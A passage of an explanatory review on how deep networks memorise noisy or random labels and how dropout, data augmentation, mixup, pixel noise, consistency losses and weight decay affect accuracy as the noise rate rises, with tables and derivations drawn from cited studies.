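| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer | 99.3% | 99.2% | 50.5% |

Without regularisers, every network fitted at least 99% of the random labels using the same training settings as for true labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Test accuracy after training on random labels was about 10%, which is chance level.

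Networks of this size have far more capacity than they need to memorise the labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can output any list of n numbers for n different inputs of d numbers each. The construction gives each picture a single score and sorts the pictures by score. The first hidden unit is active for all the pictures, the second for all but the first, the third for all but the first two, and so on. The first unit's output weight is set to give picture 1 its label, the second unit's corrects picture 2 without affecting picture 1, and the process continues through the list. For the 28-by-28 colour crops in these experiments, this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception. The proof shows only that such weights exist, but the experiments show that ordinary training also finds weights that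 fit the random labels.

### What the regularisers changed

Weight decay at each network's default strength stopped only AlexNet from memorising random labels. AlexNet still fitted 100% of the true labels with the same regulariser, so in this one network and setting, the effect of weight decay depended on whether the labels were true or random. The paper does not explain why.

Data augmentation did not stop Inception. It reached 99.93% training accuracy on random labels with random crops, and 99.28% with random flips and rotations of up to 25 degrees. The network did need more epochs and a slower reduction of the learning rate, by a factor of 0.999 per epoch instead of 0.95. (The appendix calls this the "weight decay factor", but 0.95 is the learning-rate setting.)

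Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested dropout only on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. Their Inception V3 network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without regularisers, 87.8% with weight decay, and 91.2% with both weight decay and dropout. Even at the lowest figure, the network memorised more than 1.1 million random labels. Adding dropout to weight decay increased memorisation by 3.4 percentage points, although one would expect it to reduce memorisation. The researchers give a single figure for each setup, with no spread, and did not retune any settings for random labels, so a difference of this size may mean little.

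"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" concludes that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good performance on new data. It also finds that Inception could still fit random labels without batch normalisation. For label noise, the experiments support only the narrower claim that a large network can still memorise when the usual regularisers are applied at their usual strength. They can't show whether a regulariser improves test accuracy on noisy data, because no method can beat chance when the labels are fully random. They also provide little evidence about how much regularisers slow memorisation. A regulariser that made memorisation ten times slower would look useless in these experiments if training ran long enough, but it could matter a great deal in a run of ordinary length.

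Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also varied the share of CIFAR-10 labels they redrew at random, from zero to 100%. The networks fitted every training set perfectly, while test error rose steadily to 90% as the share increased. But these runs used no explicit regularisers, so the results are only a baseline.

### Shared patterns come first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared how networks learn real and random data. In one experiment they trained a perceptron for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random labels, the examples differed much less. This suggests that real data contain patterns that a network learns quickly from any starting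 point.

They then randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and validation accuracy peaked early and then fell, as usual. To see what changed in the network, they counted how many pictures had a "critical" neighbour, an almost identical picture that the network classified differently. On CIFAR-10 the two could differ by at most 0.3 in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The share of pictures with such a neighbour rose sharply as the network moved from fitting real labels to fitting random ones. This agrees with Li and colleagues' argument about contradictory labels on similar pictures.

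Their experiment on regularisers is the one most often cited in favour of dropout. They trained a small AlexNet-style network on CIFAR-10 twice for each setting, once with the true labels and once with fully random ones. The regularisers were:

- dropout in the hidden layers, at rates from 0 to 0.9
- dropout on the input pixels, over the same range
- random noise added to the input or to the hidden units
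- weight decay, with strengths from 0 to 1
- dropout at rates from 0.03 to 0.5 combined with adversarial training, which trains the network on pictures altered slightly so as to mislead it

Arpit and colleagues plotted validation accuracy on the real data against training accuracy on the random labels. A flat curve means that stronger settings of a regulariser reduce memorisation without hurting performance on real data, while a sloping curve means that performance falls too. Dropout had the best curve of the single regularisers, and dropout with adversarial training did better. They conclude that regularisers can slow memorisation, and they present this as an extension of the work by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, who had shown that memorisation remains possible with regularisation.

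Each point on those curves combines two separate networks, one trained only on correct labels and the other only on random labels, so no network had to learn from a mixture, which is the case that matters in practice. There, wrong labels compete with correct ones for the same weights, and a dropout rate that is harmless on clean data might suppress rare but correct examples. The results are plotted as curves without a table of accuracies, so they show how the regularisers rank but not how much accuracy dropout would preserve at, say, 40% noise. The network used batch normalisation throughout, and the comparison left out data augmentation.

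### How dropout interferes with memorisation

Dropout should work best against information that a network stores in only a few units, and wrong labels seem to be stored that way. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports evidence of this from a nine-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% random labels. For each training picture, the experimenters switched off the most important units (whole channels, in convolutional layers) one at a time until the prediction changed. On average, this took 5.1 units for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The units were spread over many layers, so the memorisation was not confined to a single layer.

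Suppose one unit stores the label "truck" for a particular image of a cat. With a dropout rate of 0.5, dropout removes that unit half the times the network sees the image, and the network then fails to predict "truck". Training can fix this by copying the information to other units. If any one of k copies is enough, the chance that dropout removes them all is the dropout rate to the power k. To keep that chance at or below 1%, the network needs 2 copies at a rate of 0.1, 7 at 0.5 and 21 at 0.8. Dropout therefore makes the network use more units to memorise a label, especially at high rates, but doesn't make memorising impossible. Storing a pattern that thousands of cats share in many units is more useful, because the pattern helps the network classify all of them.

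Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this copying argument in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They trained perceptrons on MNIST with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using correct or fully randomised labels. On randomised labels, higher dropout rates slowed training and worsened the final fit. They then switched off a growing share of the trained networks' units. All the networks kept nearly all their training accuracy until that share reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on randomised labels lost accuracy much faster. This fits the idea that a memorising network makes just enough copies to survive dropout, although Morcos and colleagues did not observe the copies directly.

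At moderate rates, dropout may not discourage memorisation enough to matter. In the experiments with 10% random labels, a network trained with standard dropout at a setting of 0.4 still fitted 99.5% of the mislabelled pictures after 50 epochs. (The setting may be the share of units kept, in which case the dropout rate was 0.6.) The same paper introduces example-tied dropout, a variant meant to confine memorisation to particular units. It keeps 40% of the units always active and assigns each training picture a few of the rest, which are active only for that picture. Switching off all the picture-specific units after training cut accuracy on the mislabelled pictures from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7%. It also cut accuracy on the other training pictures by about nine points, and most of the pictures the network then got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled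 in the original dataset.

Ordinary dropout can prevent memorisation completely if the true pattern is simple enough. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained small networks on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by a fixed number such as 97. They trained on half of all possible sums and replaced 35% of the labels with random ones. Without regularisation, the network answered nearly all unseen sums correctly and also memorised the wrong labels. Some hidden neurons had periodic weights, which compute the rule, while others without this structure held the memorised labels. Removing the second group reduced accuracy on the wrong labels but hardly affected the test results. With suitable dropout, nearly all the neurons had periodic weights, and training accuracy levelled off near 65% because the network gave the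 correct answer even where the training label was wrong. With very high dropout, the network learned neither the rule nor the labels. Natural images follow no exact rule, so this result shows what dropout can do under ideal conditions.

Dropout may also help without preventing any memorisation. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, analyse a network with one hidden layer that learns to imitate another network from noisy numerical outputs. Every training step uses a new example, so there is nothing to memorise, but noise still disturbs the weights. Without dropout, the hidden units see the same examples and pick up similar errors, which add up in the output. With dropout, the units train partly on different examples, and their errors tend to cancel. The cost is that each unit trains less often and learns the true signal less well. For two hidden units that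 imitate a single one with a learning rate of 1, their formula for the best probability of keeping a unit early in training reduces to

$$r^*=\frac{12}{A+\sqrt{A(A+32)}},\qquad A=3+9\sigma^2,$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The best dropout rate, 1 − r*, is 9% without noise, 51% at σ² = 0.5 and 66% at σ² = 1. (The true outputs have a variance of 1/3.) Like the best penalty in the shrinkage example, the best dropout rate therefore rises with the noise. Mori and Mignacco find the same direction later in training. A follow-up, *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025), extends the analysis to dropout rates that change during training.

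### Test accuracy with dropout at each noise rate

The clearest figures for image classifiers come from *mixup*, in which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) compared their own method with dropout. They replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained an 18-layer residual network for 200 epochs, either without dropout or with it between the convolutional layers of each block, at rates of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The accuracies below are converted from their test errors.

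| Labels randomised | Dropout rate | Baseline best / last | Dropout best / last | Gain in best accuracy | Gain in last accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 | 87.3 / 83.4 | 91.2 / 89.6 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 81.2 / 55.4 | 85.9 / 84.5 | 4.7 | 29.1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 63.5 / 26.1 | 69.1 / 64.9 | 5.6 | 38.8 |

Dropout's gain in both best and final-epoch accuracy grows with the noise rate, and the final-epoch gain grows much more. Dropout also does more than delay memorisation, because at all three noise rates the network with dropout was more accurate at its final epoch than the baseline was at its best. The best dropout rate rose from 0.7 to 0.8 as the noise increased. Mori and Mignacco's theory predicts such a rise, but a grid of four rates is coarse.

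However, the share of the baseline's errors that dropout removes, measured at best accuracy, falls from 31% at the lowest noise rate to 25% at the middle one and 15% at the highest. The gap to clean training also widens. *mixup* includes no run with dropout on clean labels, but the same network without dropout reached 94.4% on them. Dropout's best accuracy is 3.2 points below that at 20% noise and 25.3 points below it at 80%.

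Zhang, Cisse and colleagues also measured the training error separately on real and randomised labels. The baseline fitted more than 99% of the randomised labels at every noise rate. With dropout, the network got between 84% and 87% of them wrong. This is close to the 90% expected if it had ignored them, since they were redrawn from all ten classes. But it also failed to fit 5% of the real labels at the lowest noise rate, 13% at the middle one and 30% at the highest. Some of those pictures are probably the rare ones that a network can learn only by memorising.

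These results look very different from those under standard dropout, where a network memorised 99.5% of wrong labels. The most likely reason is the dropout rate, since 0.7 and 0.8 are far above the usual range, but the two experiments also differ in network, noise rate and training length. *mixup* reports only one dropout rate for each noise rate, apparently the one with the best test error. The baseline had no setting to choose in this way, so the reported gains may be slightly too high.

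*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) found a smaller benefit from dropout on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. Adding dropout to a network that already used batch normalisation and data augmentation raised accuracy from 81.6% to 83.6% at the stopping point chosen by the paper's new rule, and from 81.8% to 83.8% at the best epoch. The spread between runs was at most 0.4 points, so the two-point gain is real, but it is about half of what *mixup* reports at the neighbouring noise rates.

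Goel and Chen (2021), in *On the Robustness of Monte Carlo Dropout Trained with Noisy Labels*, also kept dropout active at test time and averaged the predictions over several random masks. With 35% uniform noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on the human-labelled ANIMAL-10N, the networks with dropout scored higher on validation data than those without it. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give final accuracies. Goel and Chen attribute the improvement to sparsity, because in most layers dropout left more units that hardly ever responded to any image. Sparsity alone can't explain it, though, because in the experiments with 10% random labels, a network with only 40% of its weights still memorised 99.8% of the wrong labels.

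All of these tests apply dropout to the classifier itself. *Learning Deep Networks from Noisy Labels with Dropout Regularization* (Jindal, Nokleby and Chen, 2017) instead applies it to an extra layer that models the label noise. Opperman and colleagues found that, on clean data, dropout may be ineffective on smaller models and datasets.

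## Data augmentation at low, medium and high noise

Data augmentation hinders memorisation by altering the pictures, whereas dropout switches off parts of the network. Suppose a photo of a cat is labelled "truck" and has a dark spot in one corner. If the pixels are identical in every epoch, the network can learn that a dark spot in exactly that place means "truck". Random crops shift the spot by up to four pixels in each direction and sometimes cut it off. The network then has to learn a feature that all versions of the photo share and other cat photos lack, which takes longer.

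With the crops and flips described earlier, each picture has 162 versions. Over 200 epochs a network sees about 115 of them, so exact repeats are rare at first but common by the end.

Every augmented copy of a mislabelled image keeps the same wrong label, which limits the protection in two ways. First, the network can eventually learn to recognise that cat wherever it sits in the frame, much as the small Inception fitted random labels despite random crops. Second, 162 copies of one wrong label provide no more independent evidence than one copy, so augmentation can only help the network make better use of the labels it already has.

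Nishi, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Augmentation Strategies for Learning with Noisy Labels*, tested whether it matters that augmentation keeps changing the images. They trained DivideMix on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, with one fixed altered copy of every picture added to the dataset, and with fresh random crops and flips each time. At a 20% noise rate, best accuracy was 85.9%, 90.9% and 96.1% respectively. At 90% it was 27.6%, 31.2% and 76.0%. DivideMix is more elaborate than ordinary training, but the comparison suggests that most of the benefit comes from varying the images throughout training.

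### Random crops against no augmentation

Pereira, Carneiro and Cordeiro (2022), in *A Study on the Impact of Data Augmentation*, trained an 18-layer residual network on noisy versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They covered 13 basic augmentations, such as crops, flips, rotations and changes of contrast, and six advanced ones:

- AutoAugment, which applies chains of basic operations that a search has found to work well
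- RandAugment, a simpler version with only two settings to tune
- Cutout, which blanks out a square of the picture
- CutMix, which fills the square with a patch from another picture and mixes the labels to match
- AugMix, which blends several altered versions of the same picture
- mixup, which blends two different pictures and their labels

The baseline used weight decay and batch normalisation but no augmentation, so the gains come on top of those two regularisers. Pereira and colleagues describe symmetric noise as a redraw that can return the true label, although their formula assumes that it can't. On MNIST, the redraw must sometimes have returned the true label, because some networks reached 97% at a stated noise rate of 90%, which would be impossible if every flip changed the class.

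The table compares random cropping with no augmentation on the two CIFAR datasets. The gains come from the unrounded accuracies.

| Dataset | Noise rate | No augmentation, best / last | Random crop, best / last | Gain in best accuracy | Gain in last accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 72.6 / 62.3 | 82.0 / 75.7 | 9.4 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 63.0 / 39.7 | 76.0 / 54.9 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
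| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 41.5 / 18.3 | 58.7 / 27.3 | 17.2 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 40.3 / 31.4 | 52.0 / 41.2 | 11.7 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 28.9 / 16.3 | 39.5 / 21.9 | 10.5 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 8.3 / 4.9 | 15.7 / 7.9 | 7.5 | 3.0 |

Measured by best accuracy, the gain from cropping almost doubles on CIFAR-10 as noise rises, but shrinks by about a third on CIFAR-100. A likely reason is that CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class. After 80% of the labels are redrawn at random, a CIFAR-10 class has about 1,400 correct labels and a CIFAR-100 class only about 104. By the voting argument, augmentation's gain should grow with noise until the labels become nearly useless, and CIFAR-100 should reach that point at a lower noise level.

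As noise increases, the gain in last-epoch accuracy from augmentation rises and then falls on CIFAR-10, and falls throughout on CIFAR-100. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped 31 points between the best and last epochs with cropping, compared with 23 points for the baseline. Cropping alone delays memorisation, but under heavy noise the network still memorises the noisy labels within 200 epochs.

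A wider range of alterations delays it further. These are the gains in last accuracy for four augmentations, in percentage points:

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10, 20% | 50% | 80% | CIFAR-100, 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 6.0 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Crop | 13.4 | 15.3 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Crop, translation and shear | 19.4 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 15.3 | 24.1 | 11.6 |
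| Crop and AutoAugment | 21.3 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 20.3 | 20.7 | 12.2 |

Flipping gives the network only two versions of each image to fit, and its benefit at the last epoch has almost disappeared at 80% noise. With crops and AutoAugment, the benefit on CIFAR-10 is still growing at 80% noise. Whether the benefit fades as noise increases therefore depends a good deal on how much augmentation is used. The difference between weaker and stronger augmentation is much smaller at the best epoch. On CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, cropping with translation and shear peaked at 55.1% accuracy, slightly below cropping alone, but ended at 46.6%, compared with 27.3% for cropping alone.

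On MNIST, the gain from cropping grew steeply with the noise rate. Cropping raised best accuracy by 1.1 points at 20% noise, 1.9 at 50% and 22.2 at 90%, and last accuracy by 2.4, 19.2 and 63.4. Flips lowered best accuracy at all three noise rates, no doubt because a mirrored 2 is no longer a 2. With 40% asymmetric noise, cropping raised best accuracy by 11.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on CIFAR-100.

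Across both CIFAR datasets and all four kinds of synthetic noise, 226 of 240 runs with augmentation had a higher best accuracy than the baseline. These results don't support the statement by Zheng and Teng, whose bounds imply that augmentation lowers the tolerable noise rate, that the experiments show augmentation degrading performance in most cases.

The experiments have two serious gaps. Pereira and colleagues did not train on clean labels, so protection against wrong labels cannot be separated from the improvement that crops bring anyway. They also give one figure per setting, with no spread between runs. Even the best augmentation, which combined crops, AutoAugment and mixup, peaked at 65.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, while *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reached 96.3% with a multi-part recipe that also sorts the examples and uses a pretrained network.

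### The gain of 177.84%

The abstract of the study by Pereira and colleagues reports a relative gain in best accuracy of up to 177.84%. The figure appears to come from CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, where crops, AutoAugment and CutMix together raised best accuracy from 8.27% to 22.96%. Those numbers give 177.6%, which is close enough for rounding to explain the difference. (Another combination reached 23.12% in the same column, which would be 179.6%.)

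The absolute gain is 14.7 points, and the network still misclassifies more than three quarters of the test images. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise rate, the same combination gained 23.4 points, but the relative gain was only 56% because the baseline was 41.5%.

The baseline accuracy of 8.27% also looks unusually low. Posterising, which reduces the number of colour shades, added just 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 at 20% noise and 1.2 at 50%, but 5.3 at 80%. At 80% noise, all 13 augmentations that Pereira and colleagues list individually, even the mild ones, reached at least 13.5%. This suggests that the baseline run was unlucky. If its typical accuracy were 13.5%, the headline gain would fall to about 70%, and random cropping would add about 2 points at that noise rate instead of 7.5. The benefit of cropping would then shrink even faster with noise on CIFAR-100 than the table shows.

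### Too much augmentation

Pereira and colleagues also applied all the basic transformations together, including colour inversion and solarising, which inverts only the brighter pixels. On CIFAR-10, best accuracy was 64.7% at 20% noise, 51.1% at 50% and 10.5% at 80%, the last barely above chance. These results were 7.9, 11.9 and 31.0 points lower than without augmentation. On MNIST, the same combination was harmless at the two lower noise rates but cut best accuracy from 73.0% to 34.4% at 90% noise.

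A plausible explanation is that two problems compound each other. Early in training, the average gradient towards the correct label is proportional to the majority margin, which after an 80% redraw is a quarter of its value after a 20% redraw. Heavy distortion also makes images of the same class, such as cats, look less alike, so their gradients agree less. A network can learn despite either problem alone, but with both it may never find the shared pattern. Heavy distortion also hinders memorisation, which is why the same mixture ended 7.8 points above the baseline on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise, even though its best accuracy was far lower than the baseline's.

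Nishi and colleagues found a similar collapse in DivideMix, which begins with a warm-up of ordinary training on all the labels. They compared warm-ups using crops and flips with warm-ups using stronger augmentation from AutoAugment, and used the stronger augmentation afterwards in both cases. On CIFAR-10, the choice changed best accuracy by at most 0.2 points at noise rates up to 80%. At 90% noise, the network warmed up with crops and flips reached 91.9%, while the one warmed up with AutoAugment reached 35.3% and then fell to 10% by the end of training. They found that too much augmentation raised the loss on correctly labelled images and lowered it on wrongly labelled ones, which made the two groups harder to separate.

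Strong augmentation can still improve ordinary training when the noise is light. At a 20% noise rate on CIFAR-10, adding AutoAugment to crops and flips raised the best accuracy of a network trained with cross-entropy from 86.8% to 89.9%. *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) notes that weak augmentation often fails to prevent overfitting, while strong augmentation can distort the structure of the image. The best augmentation strength depends on the noise rate but, unlike that of weight decay or dropout, does not simply rise with it, because stronger distortion also weakens the signal.

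### Blending pictures and labels

Mixup trains the network on weighted averages of two random training examples:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Here x is the picture, y is its label vector, with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, and λ is a random weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a cat wrongly labelled "truck" gets a weight of 0.4 and a correctly labelled frog gets 0.6. The target is then 60% frog and only 40% truck, the wrong label. In the next epoch the cat has a different partner and a different weight. With 50,000 pictures there are about 1.25 billion pairs, so the network can't memorise them one by one.

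Mixup blends pairs of pictures and their labels without removing any wrong labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong, both labels are correct in 64% of pairs and both are wrong in 4%. If 80% are wrong, those shares swap. Mixup also trains the network to change its predictions smoothly between one picture and another, which is easier to do by learning a real pattern than by memorising exceptions.

A setting α controls the strength of the blending. When α is 1, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and when α is 32, about nine weights in ten lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tried values from 1 to 32 in their experiments with redrawn labels on CIFAR-10 and reported the best. The table compares their gains with those of Pereira and colleagues, who used default settings. Each cell gives the gain in best accuracy, then in last accuracy, in points over that study's own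 baseline.

| Noise rate | Crop (Pereira) | Mixup (Pereira) | Crop and mixup (Pereira) | Tuned mixup (Zhang, Cisse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.4 / 13.4 | 1.8 / 3.8 | 11.9 / 19.6 | 6.8 / 10.2 |
| 50% | 13.1 / 15.3 | 2.1 / 3.0 | 14.2 / 34.3 | 7.5 / 31.9 |
| 80% | 17.2 / 9.0 | 2.8 / 2.2 | 20.1 / 30.8 | 11.2 / 43.0 |

Mixup with default settings does little on its own, and random cropping helps far more. Adding mixup to crops raises accuracy by only 1 to 3 points at the best epoch but by up to 22 at the last, so it mainly prevents accuracy from falling late in training. Tuned mixup does better, even though its baseline very probably included crops and flips already, since that baseline reached 94.4% on clean labels. The best α was 8 at the lowest noise rate and 32 at the other two. On clean ImageNet, by contrast, values between 0.1 and 0.4 worked well and large ones made the network underfit.

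With tuned mixup, the network failed to fit about 86% of the redrawn labels at all three noise rates, much as it did with dropout. But it failed to fit only 2%, 6% and 19% of the real labels, compared with up to 30% with dropout, so mixup resisted the noise similarly while fitting more of the real labels. Most of its gain seems specific to noise, since mixup with α = 1 raised the same network's accuracy by only 1.4 points on clean CIFAR-10 labels.

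Further tests on clean CIFAR-10 show that blending the labels matters. Test error was 5.5% without mixing, 4.2% with mixup, and 5.2% when Zhang, Cisse and colleagues blended the pictures but kept only the dominant picture's label.

Mixup can also reduce accuracy. *SelectMix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained an 18-layer residual network for 200 epochs on data in which every flipped label was changed to a different class. On MNIST, final accuracy was 71.2% with mixup and 99.3% without it at 50% noise, and 32.7% with mixup and 97.6% without it at 80% noise. The best accuracies with and without mixup were within 1.5 points of each other. On CIFAR-10, mixup never hurt, and it raised best accuracy by 5.5, 1.4, 5.3 and 25.1 points at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% noise. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which cites a 12-point loss from mixup on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise.

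One possible reason for the late collapse on MNIST is that mixup creates wrong labels of its own. A 3 laid over a 6 can look like an 8, but its label will be part 3 and part 6. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) proves that mixup produces some such labels in nearly all classification problems, and argues that a network trained for long enough will fit these labels too.

### Adding noise to the pixels

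The simplest way to vary a picture is to add random noise to every pixel. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Noise Boosts DNN Generalization under Label Noise*, did this with Gaussian noise and redrew a share of the labels at random from all the classes. They trained every network to convergence without dropout or early stopping and averaged the results of three runs. The table gives the gain in accuracy over the same network without pixel noise.

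| Dataset | Clean labels | 20% redrawn | 50% redrawn | 80% redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 53.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 14.5 | 24.8 | 43.5 |
| Brain scans (Alzheimer's or healthy) | −3.3 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| Two classes from mini-ImageNet | 6.2 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 2.2 |

The gain from augmentation grows with the noise rate on every dataset except mini-ImageNet, a set of more detailed colour photos, where the gain at the highest rate is about the size of the spread between runs. The mini-ImageNet test used only 800 training pictures, and randomly redrawing 80% of the labels from two classes leaves 40% of them wrong, close to the 50% at which labels carry no information. The Fashion-MNIST row is somewhat suspect because the baseline's 99.0% on clean labels is far above what small networks usually achieve on that dataset.

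In a separate test on MNIST, the best amount of pixel noise rose with label noise, and accuracy fell beyond that amount. At 80% label noise, Gaussian noise worked better as it got stronger, while blurring worked worse. Pixel noise can also reduce accuracy when labels are correct. In the mixup experiments on clean CIFAR-10, the largest amount of pixel noise raised test error from 5.5% to 7.2%.

Zeng and colleagues explain the benefit by arguing that pixel noise limits how much the weights can store about the pictures. In bits, their limit is

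$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where μ is the average pixel value and σ² the variance of the noise. If both are 0.5, the limit is half a bit. But a formula of this kind applies to a single pixel, and an MNIST picture has 784 of them, which allows about 390 bits per picture. Telling 50,000 pictures apart takes only 16 bits. The noise therefore leaves ample room for memorisation, and it probably helps for the same reason as crops do, by making each picture harder to pin down.

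### Agreement between two versions of a picture

If memorised labels depend on details that augmentation disturbs, the network's prediction should change when the picture is augmented. Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise*, tested this on CIFAR-100 by measuring the share of training pictures for which a network predicts the same class before and after augmentation. As networks overfitted to noisy labels, this share fell along with validation accuracy, and it fell much further for wrongly labelled pictures than for correctly labelled ones.

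They then trained networks to agree with themselves. Their loss uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. For two augmented versions of a picture, with predictions p₁ and p₂ and label y, the loss is

$$\mathrm{JS}_\pi\!\left(y,\tfrac{p_1+p_2}{2}\right)+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{JS}_{1/2}(p_1,p_2).$$

The first term pulls the average prediction towards the label, and π is a weight between 0 and 1. The second is the consistency term, which doesn't involve the label, so a wrong label can distort only the first term.

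Englesson and Azizpour used a 34-layer residual network, tuned every loss function with the same effort and averaged five runs. They also trained on clean labels, which shows how much of the gain is specific to noise. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Dataset | Noise rate | Cross-entropy | JS loss without consistency | JS loss with consistency | Gain from consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 95.8 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 0.0 |
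| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 91.6 | 94.5 | 95.3 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 82.0 | 89.6 | 91.6 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 77.6 | 78.0 | 79.3 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 65.7 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 44.4 | 64.4 | 70.2 | 5.8 |

On both datasets, the gain from consistency grows with symmetric noise and is well above the gain on clean labels. The largest gain was 14.3 points, under 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100. In a further test at 40% noise on CIFAR-100, adding a second version of each picture helped only when the loss included the consistency term. Validation accuracy was 71.0% with one version, 68.7% when the loss used the average of two predictions without the consistency term, and 74.3% with that term. The benefit came mostly from the mislabelled pictures. Accuracy was 74.1% when the full loss was applied only to those, 72.9% when it was applied only to the correctly labelled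 ones, and 74.7% when it was applied to all of them.

Even with the consistency term, the gap to clean training on CIFAR-100 widened from 1.2 points at 20% noise to 9.1 points at 60%. With cross-entropy, it widened from 11.9 to 33.2 points over the same range.

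## Weight decay at rising noise rates

Augmentation keeps changing the pictures, whereas weight decay limits how far any single picture can move the weights. The limit has a simple form for a linear classifier, which is how the last layer of most networks works. It gives each class k a weight vector w_k and scores a picture with features x as w_k·x. Training settles when the pull of decay balances the push from the data. For cross-entropy over n pictures, this happens at

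$$w_k=\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_i (y_{ik}-p_{ik})\,x_i,$$

where y_ik is 1 if picture i carries label k and 0 otherwise, and p_ik is the predicted probability. Each picture therefore adds its own features to the weights, multiplied by a number between −1 and 1 and divided by λn.

Take a cat labelled "truck". Split its features into a part that it shares with other cats and a quirk q that no other picture has. If the shared part gives "cat" a lead of g over "truck", the network can memorise the wrong label only if

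$$\frac{\|q\|^2}{\lambda n}>g.$$

With 50,000 pictures and the common decay strength λ = 0.0005, λn is 25. If the features unique to one picture have a squared length of 50, they can overturn a lead of up to 50/25 = 2. Stronger decay lowers that limit. As in ridge regression, the same decay barely restrains features that many pictures share.

Weight decay strong enough to stop a model from learning wrong labels can also stop it from learning the hairless cat's correct label. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) describes this effect in language models, for rare tokens (words or pieces of words). As weight decay increased, the models did worse on rare tokens and learned them more slowly, while performance on common tokens hardly dropped. The average training loss barely changed, so anyone tracking only that number would have missed the damage.

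Weight decay doesn't have to hurt rare classes, though. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (2022) trained image classifiers on data in which a few classes had most of the pictures. Giving small classes more influence on the loss raised accuracy from 46.1% to 47.1%, and adding weight decay raised it to 52.4%. But this remedy requires knowing which classes are small, so it can't single out rare examples within a class, such as hairless cats that have the same label as every other cat. Larger datasets also needed weaker decay, as the inequality predicts, because only the product λn matters.

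### Why one strength cannot suit every noise rate

The lead g shrinks as labels get noisier. If the shared features reproduce the mix of labels on cat pictures, g is the logarithm of the ratio of cat pictures labelled "cat" to those labelled "truck". The table assumes ten classes, 50,000 pictures, and symmetric noise in which every flip changes the class.

| Noise rate | Lead g | Weakest decay that stops a quirk of squared length 50 |
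|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.58 | 0.00028 |
| 50% | 2.20 | 0.00046 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.0012 |
| 85% | 0.46 | 0.0022 |

A weight decay strength of 0.0005 is enough at 20% and 50% label noise but too weak at 80%. The required strength rises about fourfold between the lowest noise rate and 80%, while the shrinkage example gave a rise of about sixtyfold. Theory therefore predicts the direction of the change much better than its size.

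The strength of weight decay also has an upper limit, at least in networks with several layers. Suppose two successive weights, a and b, multiply the input. Training on the data increases a at a rate of s·b and b at a rate of s·a, where s measures how strongly the labels favour the right answer. Decay reduces them at rates of λa and λb. If both start small and equal, they grow only if s is larger than λ, and otherwise they shrink to zero. Since s is proportional to the majority margin, it is seven times smaller at 80% noise than at 20%. The usable range of decay strengths therefore narrows from both ends as noise rises, and on a hard dataset it may disappear well before the labels become useless.

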